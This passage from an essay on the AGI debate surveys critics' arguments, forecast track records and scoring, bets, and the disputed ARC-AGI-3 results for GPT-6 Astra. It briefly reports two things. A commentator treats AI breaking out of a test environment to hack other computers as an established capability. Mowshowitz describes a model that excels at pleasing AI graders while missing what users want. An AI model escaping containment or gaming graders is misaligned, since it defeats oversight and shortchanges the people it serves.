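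Other critics of the AI industry think Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects to the word "normal" and contrasts it with the title of their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the word for the opposite reason, arguing that the future Narayanan describes, in which AI automates ever larger parts of most occupations, would be very strange.

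### One quantity or many

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks debates about AGI go wrong when they treat intelligence as a quantity that a machine can keep gaining. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, she contrasted this with the view, common among people who study minds, that intelligence is a collection of abilities suited to a creature's way of life. On this view, an octopus and a bat have different kinds of intelligence. In an earlier paper, "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", she called it a fallacy to believe that progress on narrow tasks is progress towards general intelligence. Borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother, she likened this belief to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

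Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a set of unrelated technologies, and prefer to call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". They also link the idea of general intelligence to the history of IQ testing and eugenics. Bender had already criticised Microsoft's "Sparks" paper for taking its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement in which psychologists defended IQ research and claims about group differences. The statement was a poor choice of source, but that doesn't show that we can't compare what machines and people can do.

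Bender's best-known argument, from a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, concerns an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the inhabitants' messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear and can't help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn meaning.

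The argument was about systems trained on text alone. Today's models also learn from images and from the results of running code, so the octopus now has some contact with the islands. A language model can also give sensible advice about bears, because people have written so much about them. No benchmark could settle whether it understands the advice, since any score is compatible with either answer. But the results of 2026 do refute the inference that a system that doesn't understand can't do difficult intellectual work, since a proof that passes a checker is valid whether or not the system that wrote it understood it.

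Narayanan and Kapoor agree that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. They would rather discuss *power*, the ability to change one's environment, which people have increased through technology without becoming biologically more intelligent. They call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

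*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes the claim true by construction, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human team. The claim can then hold even when the human contributes nothing, as happened in chess. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted teams of a human and a computer, which for years could beat computers alone. By about 2013 the human had nothing useful to add. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the speed of calculation that chess requires, which they think matters in few other areas. The post offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample, since AlphaFold raised accuracy from about 40% to 90% in a field where lack of speed had not been what held people back.

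The post also says that things can be ranked even when they have many dimensions. Every reader, for instance, is smarter than a mouse. An example with invented scores shows when this reply works.

| | Mathematics | Running a project | Handling an unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 95 | 30 | 40 |
| Person | 40 | 70 | 80 |

With equal weights, the person wins by 63 to 55. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total and the other two columns for 20% each, the AI system wins by 71 to 54. The question of which is more intelligent has no answer until someone chooses the weights. But if the system scored higher in every column, it would win with any weights. People easily rank themselves above mice because they score higher in nearly every column anyone thinks to include.

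The objection is strong while AI's abilities are uneven and would weaken if the gaps closed. In 2025 Mitchell and colleagues found that o3 could match people's accuracy on simple visual puzzles presented as text, but that the rules it gave for its answers relied on superficial features more often than people's did. A score on one test can therefore rise without the broader ability people expect to come with it.

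Believers can point out that models that do better on one kind of test usually do better on others, much as people's scores on different mental tests correlate (the g factor). But this could be because larger models with more training improve at everything their developers care about. The correlation gives forecasters a reason to use an overall index, but it doesn't show that a single thing called intelligence lies behind it. Someone who thinks the concept is hopeless can still make forecasts about AI, since transformative AI is defined by its effects and OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work.

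### Whether to plan for it

A person could expect AGI within five years and still think governments shouldn't organise their policies around it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for this, although they don't share the expectation. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies, for example, would concentrate power in them and leave everyone else dependent on their security. They prefer *resilience* (measures that limit damage whatever its cause) and research that reduces uncertainty.

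Their disagreement with believers can be put as a simple decision. Let *p* be the probability of AGI within the period in question. A measure brings a net benefit *B* if AGI comes, and a net cost *C* if it doesn't. It is worth taking when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a measure has a net cost of 1 if AGI doesn't arrive and a net benefit of 9 if it does. It is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that AGI arrives, is above 10%. If the cost and benefit are both 5, *p* must be above 50%. A government that can't tell whether *p* is 5% or 60% should therefore prefer measures that are worthwhile at both values, such as better defences against hackers, which are useful whether or not AGI arrives.

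Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, listed in their index *At a glance*, that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. The believers' best reply is that a government's decisions imply an estimate even if it refuses to write one down. If it rejects the measure that costs 1 and could save 9, it is acting as though *p* were below 10%.

"AGI is not a milestone" argues that no threshold of capability will have sudden effects. If so, a law that takes effect when a company announces AGI would start on an arbitrary day. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, concludes that AI safety laws aimed at AGI now would be premature and would solve the wrong problems.

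Waiting is also risky, because governments are slow. Narayanan told Mounk that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with social media after it began to have massive effects. He concludes that governments must respond faster. A believer can use the same example to argue that governments should start before the effects are obvious.

The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz says that almost every policy under serious consideration in August 2026 had clear benefits and few downsides, including safety testing, audits, transparency and more expertise in government. He thinks that expecting AI to become much more capable is enough reason to support these, while the case for measures with serious downsides, such as an international pause, depends on expecting superintelligence soon.

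Individuals face the same choice. In his talk, Narayanan contrasted people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before their skills become worthless with people who are building skills that complement AI. If the first group is wrong, he said, they will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to learn. Most people can do some of both, though, so they don't have to plan for only one future.

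Events in 2026 strengthened the case for some specific planning inside AI companies. *AI #193* reports that Anthropic warned investors it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company in that position needs a plan for it. Whether a national government should reorganise its economic policy on the same evidence is a much harder question, because the answer depends on what the measures would cost, which benchmarks don't measure.

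### Are sceptics reopening settled questions?

Ball complains that people are still arguing about whether AI could autonomously make mathematical breakthroughs or break out of a test environment and hack other computers. He says "that debate is settled and was settled quite a while ago". He is right about those questions, and the view that such abilities are science fiction is an outdated starting point for any further discussion.

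But both of his examples concern what AI can do. Narayanan said in July that AI was advancing very rapidly in software and in AI research, and he disagrees with believers about what follows from those advances. Ball thinks adoption is at a very early stage, so he and Narayanan agree about the present state of the economy but differ over how to extrapolate from it. A commenter who uses AI at work every day disputed the progress itself, telling Patel that what he described "is not what I am seeing at all".

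Narayanan and Kapoor also defend changing the test after a machine passes it. They compare AI research to climbing a mountain and reaching a false summit. For decades people thought that a machine able to pass the Turing test, by convincing someone in conversation that it was human, could do almost anything a person can. Language models arguably passed the test but couldn't do this, so it was reasonable to look for a better one. This defence works if a sceptic can say what the old test missed, but it is much weaker if they notice the flaw only after a machine has passed. It therefore helps if sceptics say in advance what observation would change their minds.

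| Claim | Observation that would count most against it |
|---|---|
| Present methods won't lead to AGI | A language model with ordinary tools learns an unfamiliar job from about as much instruction and practice as a new employee gets, then does it as reliably for months |
| AI will change society slowly | Within a few years, large firms in many industries reorganise around AI, and national productivity grows far faster than it did with electricity or computers |
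| AGI is an unsound concept | One system outperforms skilled people at every broad kind of cognitive task, including kinds that its critics devise afterwards, so that the choice of weights no longer matters |
| Planning around AGI is a mistake | A sudden advance causes serious harm that general resilience measures fail to contain and that affordable, AGI-specific preparation would have prevented |

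## Missed dates, changed definitions and claims that AGI has arrived

Few public predictions about AGI come with a list of observations that would refute them. More often, someone names a year, it passes without AGI, and they name a later one. Critics tend to call this evasion, and sometimes they are right. But a forecaster who reasons well will also name later dates as the years pass, so changing the date doesn't by itself prove evasion.

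### How fast an honest date recedes

Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability of AGI evenly over the ten years from 2026 to 2035. Her median is the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without AGI, she spreads the probability evenly over the remaining nine years, and her median moves six months, to the middle of 2031, even though she has learned only that AGI didn't arrive in 2026.

Another forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, about 13%. His median is also the end of 2030, because the chance of five years passing without AGI is 0.87^5, or about one half. But his median moves a full year later with every year that passes without AGI, so it stays five years away.

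| AGI hasn't arrived by the end of | Median, spread evenly over 2026–2035 | Median, constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (the starting point) | end of 2030 | end of 2030 |
| 2026 | mid-2031 | end of 2031 |
| 2028 | mid-2032 | end of 2033 |
| 2030 | mid-2033 | end of 2035 |

The date can recede even faster than this. Anna, the invented forecaster whose median was 2031, would have a median later than 2045 if 2033 ended without AGI, even though she hadn't changed her mind about anything.

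Repeated failures of confident forecasts are a much better sign that a forecaster is unreliable. Someone who says that AGI is 90% likely within two years, and repeats this every two years, should be wrong one time in ten. If they are wrong three times in a row, either they have had one-in-a-thousand bad luck or their 90% meant very little. Someone who gives even odds of AGI within five years should expect to be wrong twice in a row a quarter of the time.

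The best test is to score forecasts. The Brier score, which is the usual method, takes the probability *p* that a person gave to an event and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score measures a forecast's squared error, so lower is better. If 2026 ends without AGI, a forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by then scores 0.01, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.81. One question isn't enough to compare forecasters, though, since a person who says 0% every year will have a perfect record until the year AGI arrives. A fair comparison needs many questions about nearer milestones.

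Nathan Benaich, an investor, does something like this in the *State of AI Report*, which he has published every autumn since 2018. According to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), Benaich marked his ten predictions from 2025 as two right, five partly right and three wrong. Where a prediction had several conditions, he counted all of them, not just the easiest. In October 2026 he made nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". He doesn't define AGI, so it's hard to see how he will mark that prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which Lee uses for comparison, even requires that the AI cost no more than five times as much as a person.

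### The believers' record

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks 12 well-known predictions about AI. By August it had settled five. It marked one as right, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marked four as wrong: Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code.

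One in five is a poor score, but the editors choose the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Some of the wrong predictions were also much closer than others. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's prediction was therefore wrong for everyone else but roughly right for his own company, where it came true slightly late.

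The writer Casey Mock is harsher, saying that the predictions of people who warn of AI catastrophe have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Marcus quotes him with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Mock's main complaint is that these people spent years imagining uncontrollable AI and never considered what the current American government would do with the technology. That may be fair, but it is separate from whether they overestimated how quickly AI would improve.

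Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI, has one of the longest records. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, at a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. A log-normal curve rises quickly to a peak and then tails off slowly, so its median lies between the mode and the mean. Counting from the end of 2011, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16, and the median is:

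(13 × 16²)^(1/3) ≈ 15 years

On Legg's curve, AGI was about as likely as not to have arrived by now, around the end of 2026, so nobody can yet call him right or wrong. In a 2023 interview he still gave even odds of AGI by 2028. His consistency is impressive in a field where many people have changed their dates several times, and the forecast looked far bolder in 2011 than it does today. He did less well in predicting an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Nobody had publicly shown a single system like that by the end of 2019.

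The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed some people who believed AGI was near. Altman had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between its faster and slower versions made it seem worse than it was, and many users asked for the old model back. GPT-5 was only a small step beyond o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, but it was a very large step beyond the original GPT-4, and METR's measurement put it on the existing trend. Some people still concluded that AGI was much further off. People had expected too much from a new version number, and those who sharply lengthened their timelines that summer, then shortened them again when coding agents improved in November, were mostly reacting to the news.

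Sutskever gave a longer range that November. Patel asked him when a system would be able to learn as well as a human and become superhuman as a result, and he said "5 to 20" years, or 2030 to 2045. Two years earlier he had thought that superintelligence could arrive within ten years. The two statements overlap in the early 2030s, so it's hard to say how much his view had changed. But he had become less impressed by the prevailing approach. He said that what people were doing would "go some distance and then peter out", and that it was "very hard to feel the AGI", even for most people who work on AI.

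He also predicted, without giving a date, that once AI began to feel powerful, the companies would become much more paranoid about safety and fierce competitors would start to cooperate on it. Within a year OpenAI had abandoned the planned rollout of one model over safety concerns and AI executives had jointly called for a slowdown, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It is too early to judge his prediction that current methods will peter out, because he expected them to keep improving for a while first.

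### "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is the most closely examined of the believers' forecasts. Five researchers with the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month scenario in which AI agents speed up AI research, and the better models that result speed it up further. The scenario reaches AGI in 2027 and then splits into two endings. The researchers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Many readers took 2027 as the prediction because of the title.

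They included enough measurable quantities for anyone to check the scenario against events, and in February 2026 they graded it themselves. They put actual progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and, Observer reports, moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months (32 / 0.65) and happen in spring 2029.

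The overall percentage combines predictions that varied in accuracy. Observer thinks the scenario did best on coding and research agents, which had improved enormously, while agents for ordinary consumers had struggled. For example, Instant Checkout, which OpenAI piloted with the retailer Walmart, had underwhelming results. Readers of the AI Futures Project blog argued about whether the grading was too harsh, and one posted a revised figure of 70% for mid-March that came from ChatGPT.

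The dates then moved earlier again. Lee reports that in the group's April update, Daniel Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his date for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming at an AI company. By November the group apparently gave at least even odds to the full automation of AI research by the end of 2027. These milestones aren't the same as AGI or as each other, so part of the movement comes from comparing different things. But the researchers published their reasons each time, and their dates have moved both earlier and later. They also graded their own forecast at 65%, which they would have had no reason to do if they only wanted to protect a failed prophecy.

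None of this makes "AI 2027" accurate. In early 2026 its authors thought they had overestimated the speed of progress, and after METR's findings about Anthropic they thought they had overcorrected. Their estimates will probably keep shifting by a year or two, so it would be unwise to build a plan that depends on any one of them.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics are usually right that AGI won't arrive within the year, which is easy to predict, but they have been worse at predicting what AI would be able to do next. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42. On this question the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1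 is the worst possible score and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress. The same panel's median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2050. Because these experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks, that date may well be too late, but it is unclear by how much, since the benchmarks leave out most of what makes a 90th-percentile professional useful.

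In spring 2025, doubters could also cite the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which o3 scored about 3% and the average person scored 60%. Every earlier GPT model had scored zero or close to it. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, according to the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*.

The designers had always described ARC-AGI-2 as a low bar, which a system could clear without being an AGI. That is a sensible position, but anyone who used low scores as evidence against near-term AGI must count a pass as evidence for it, by the rule that Yudkowsky called conservation of expected evidence. A sceptic can say that 95.8% is weak evidence, but not that 3% was strong evidence and 95.8% is negligible, unless they had been nearly certain that models would soon pass.

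ARC Prize did better than most at admitting this sort of mistake. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its staff expected that even an AI that solved one of the unfamiliar games would need many more actions than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states this hypothesis and reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline.

### Bets

Several people have tried to settle the argument about AGI with bets, which require both sides to agree on terms before the result is known.

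On 30 December 2024 Marcus agreed to the best known of these bets with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage would normally accept these odds only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%. But both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the outcome decides only who picks the charities. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they seem.

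The tasks fall into roughly three levels of difficulty:

- Four are things that ordinary adults might do: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert: write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
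- Four are at the limits of human ability: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide and may take months. Ten separate specialised systems would not qualify, but some tailoring is allowed, up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work on each task.

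The deadline was still 13 months away in late November 2026. The proof task looked hard in 2024 but looks easier now that OpenAI has, according to the AGI Society, used Astra to formalise its proposed Navier–Stokes proof. The terms, however, require success on 20 papers out of 20 from different areas. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are also relevant to the video-game task. Marcus still has the easier side of the bet, because Brundage can lose only two of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage must win all the others, including the Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement.

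Marcus and other experts also offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet in 2022, after Musk had said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, but Musk didn't take it. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who doubted short timelines, based a bet on benchmarks and came to regret it. They offered even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur before 2026. The list included scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and a training run that used $1 billion of hardware. By February 2025, traders on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning.

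### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and suggested that people would later date AGI's creation to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Live Science. He told another interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Earlier in the year, he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

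OpenAI itself was more careful and made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote an essay, "An Alien Mind", to accompany the launch. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he thought AI could only "simulate facets of human behaviour" and said that the results of training often surprise the developers.

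Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less cautious. On 6 September he posted on X that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's systems, and that "AGI has arrived". This was at least his third position on AGI that year. HotNews.ro's *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*, TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* and Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra* together report the other positions.

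| Date | What Huang meant by AGI | Had it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | software that does reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence | not yet, but within five years |
| March 2026 | an agent that creates a billion-dollar business, however briefly | yes |
| 26 August 2026 | no definition; such milestones are "kind of senseless at this point" | yes, "for many tasks" |
| 6 September 2026 | no definition | yes |

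Huang would have had a decent case if he had kept to his 2023 definition of AGI. Astra does reasonably well on a very large number of tests that people also take, so he could have said that his forecast had come true two years early. Instead, he left "AGI" undefined in a post that also advertised his hardware. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also claims that AGI is here, but describes him as sounding more like a marketer than someone reporting a measurement.

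Investors reacted little to the announcement. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) reports economists' argument that if explosive growth were coming, it should show up in real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up.

### Two scores for one model

Much of the argument about Astra was over two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, that ARC Prize published on the same day. Both came from testing the same model on the same unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but Astra could remember more in one test than in the other.

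A language model playing this kind of game receives a new request for every move. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra lost its private reasoning between requests and kept only the notes it had chosen to write down. Under the "provider adapter" harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed, Astra kept its reasoning between requests, and the software condensed the record when it grew too long.

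ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous scores come from different settings, so the fairest comparisons are 62.7% with 98.6%, or 54.8% with 99.9%. Extra thinking mostly helped a lot without the adapter but made almost no difference with it. This suggests that Astra could work out the rules of the games fairly easily but had great difficulty keeping track of what it had worked out. Astra also ran about 3.7 times faster with the adapter, and used about half as many tokens (the units of text that models process) on the games it solved both with and without it.

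The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap to the software, which is only half right because the adapter contained no knowledge of the games and Astra still had to solve them. The human testers could remember their own thoughts, so 99.9% is the better number for comparing Astra with people. The lower score is better for comparing it with other companies' models, since all of them run under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and on that view Astra still fell short. The article's stronger point is that OpenAI revised five of its own published results after the launch, which is a good reason to prefer results from outside testers.

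OpenAI's lead soon shrank. Live Science said rival developers couldn't use the adapter, but by 22 November the leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC-AGI-3, which had been nearly impossible about four months earlier, was now of little use for ranking the best systems. Most smaller or cheaper models were far behind. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

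### What the evaluators and critics concluded

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had said before anyone passed the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its mind to avoid an unwelcome result. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency". He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

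The AGI Society pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It also objected to pooling the achievements of several systems. A different, unreleased model had found OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but the company announced it within days of the launch, which made the two pieces of news easy to conflate. If one system is brilliant at mathematics and another at playing unfamiliar games, it doesn't follow that either is general.

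In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on launch day that Astra looked like a genuine advance. He also felt "*extraordinarily* vindicated", or close to those words, because ARC Prize had found Astra keeping compact symbolic notes on each game's objects and rules. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and the notes support him on that. But he has also argued that neural networks need such machinery built in, and Astra seems to have made up its own notation as it went along. This gives some support to the view that a network can learn to use symbols by itself.

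He predicted that Astra would do best in areas where a computer can check the answer and would struggle with open-ended work. That has held up so far. Its successor, GPT-6.2, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can infer unstated goals. But in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that feedback on the new Astra was mostly negative. Mowshowitz describes it as having very high intelligence but "very low wisdom". He says it solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing whatever an AI grader would mark highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

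### The *Nature* comment

Well before Astra, some people had argued with far more care than Huang that AGI already existed. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, who argued that people demand things of AGI that they would never demand of a person. In their view, a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, know every subject, think in a human way or be superhuman. No individual can do everything that humans can do, yet everyone agrees that individuals have general intelligence. They thought the leading language models already qualified by the standards we apply to each other.

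This argument usefully exposes inconsistent standards, but AI ability is uneven across tasks, so the same test results are a poorer guide to a model's general competence than to a person's.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make a similar objection, that success on tasks isn't the same as flexible and reliable competence in new situations. They also accuse Chen and his colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust ability across a wide range of environments, and cite a formal definition of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. In simplified form it is:

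intelligence = sum over all environments of [2^(−*K*) × *V*]

*V* is how well the system does in an environment, on average, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

This definition supports the objection less than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. It gives every system a score but sets no threshold for AGI. *K* also can't be calculated in general, so nobody can work out a real system's exact score. Legg hadn't defined AGI when he named it some years earlier. The old meaning stressed generality and coping with novelty, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say, but it was never precise enough for anyone to prove that Chen and his colleagues had departed from it.

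### Who has moved the goalposts

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser observes that researchers used to move the threshold for AGI after every advance so that machines still fell short, whereas AI companies are now trying to remove it.

Among the believers, Huang first defined AGI by a test of normal human intelligence, then by a short-lived business, and later gave no definition. Brockman said in the spring that an AGI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In September, when Astra was completing 41.4% of the workflows in AutomationBench, he declared that AGI had arrived, but he didn't claim that Astra met the definition in OpenAI's charter.

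Others have always set a low bar for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued with Peter Norvig in 2023 that AGI was already here, because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks that nobody trained it for. He told Musser that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence. In his view, generality is separate from skill, and the early language models were general but not very good. This position is consistent, and it makes the arrival of AGI much less significant.

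Sceptics have tended to make their standards for AGI stricter. In 2025 Marcus helped to write a definition of AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. When he answered Huang, he instead used the ten tasks from his bet, and Forrester objects that several of these describe superintelligence. That is fair, since hardly any well-educated adults write Pulitzer-calibre books. Marcus didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra, as he had published them long before it existed. But he and Brundage agreed only that success at eight would be strong evidence for AGI. They never said that failure would rule out AGI, so the tasks can't show that Huang was wrong.

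Even Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, now seems to want more than it used to imply. He told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Many people also lack that spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, wants a system that learns from far less data than today's models need. His objection is closer to what Chollet and ARC Prize mean by intelligence, and it would still apply to a model that did every job perfectly.

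Some researchers are trying to settle how to measure AGI before the next result comes in. In March 2026, days before the podcast in which Huang first said AGI had been achieved, Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way of measuring progress towards it that draws on decades of psychology (Fortune, 2026). ARC Prize is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and whether an AI can improve itself. If AI systems solve its next test at least as quickly as the previous one, the argument over what a perfect score means will start again within the year.

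## Faith, conspiracy and hype: how critics and social scientists explain the belief

Those who think the case for near-term AGI is weak have to explain why so many well-informed people accept it. Some scholars think the belief is a religious hope expressed in technical language. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven compares it to a conspiracy theory. Others see it mainly as hype, which companies and investors encourage because promises attract money. These explanations are compatible, since a company can profit from a hope that began as religious.

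### An apocalypse without God

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made the most detailed case for the religious explanation. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it.

He finds the same elements in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes their view that people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think before their bodies fail. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to rescue people soon by letting them copy ("upload") their minds into machines, live for ever in a virtual world, and even bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

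The comparison works much better for Moravec and Kurzweil than for most people who expect AGI soon.

| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil | People with short timelines today |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | evil powers make good people suffer | bodies limit minds and then die | no shared answer |
| What will change it | God, following a plan | technological evolution, which is inevitable | AI research, which some of them want to stop |
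| When | soon | soon | ideally, a probability for each date |
| What comes next | a kingdom free of evil | a virtual world of intelligent machines and uploaded minds | anything from cures for diseases to human extinction |
| What happens to people | the faithful receive glorified bodies | they become software and live for ever | no shared answer |

Kurzweil has called his own work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion, so his own words support the religious comparison. But a forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2031 needn't think that bodies are a prison, that the dead will return or that anything is preordained. She shares with the ancient writers the expectation of a huge change soon, but people who warned of nuclear war in the 1950s also had that expectation, and had good reasons for it.

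Ruby Thelot, writing for the Social Science Research Council in February 2026, adds another parallel. In many stories about AI, as in many Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, upheaval has to come before paradise. Eliezer Yudkowsky fits this pattern only in part. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a book review (Farrell, 2025), lists perfect health and immortality among Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity. But apocalyptic writers promised that the faithful would be saved, and they didn't ask anyone to prevent the Last Judgement. Yudkowsky thinks that if companies build superintelligence now, it will kill everyone, including those who saw it coming, and he wants governments to stop them.

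Geraci also claims that these hopes result from the Judaeo-Christian beliefs that pervade Western culture. He supports this by comparing the West with Japan, where people influenced by Shinto find spiritual power in objects as well as living things. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots. If he is right, the machine apocalypse should appeal less to people in Japan. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese founder of SoftBank, fits this prediction poorly, since he has predicted superintelligence for years and his company led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. But he has spent much of his career dealing with Silicon Valley, so his example doesn't refute a claim about a whole culture. A much better test would be to survey people in several countries about their religious background and when they expect AGI.

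### The TESCREAL bundle

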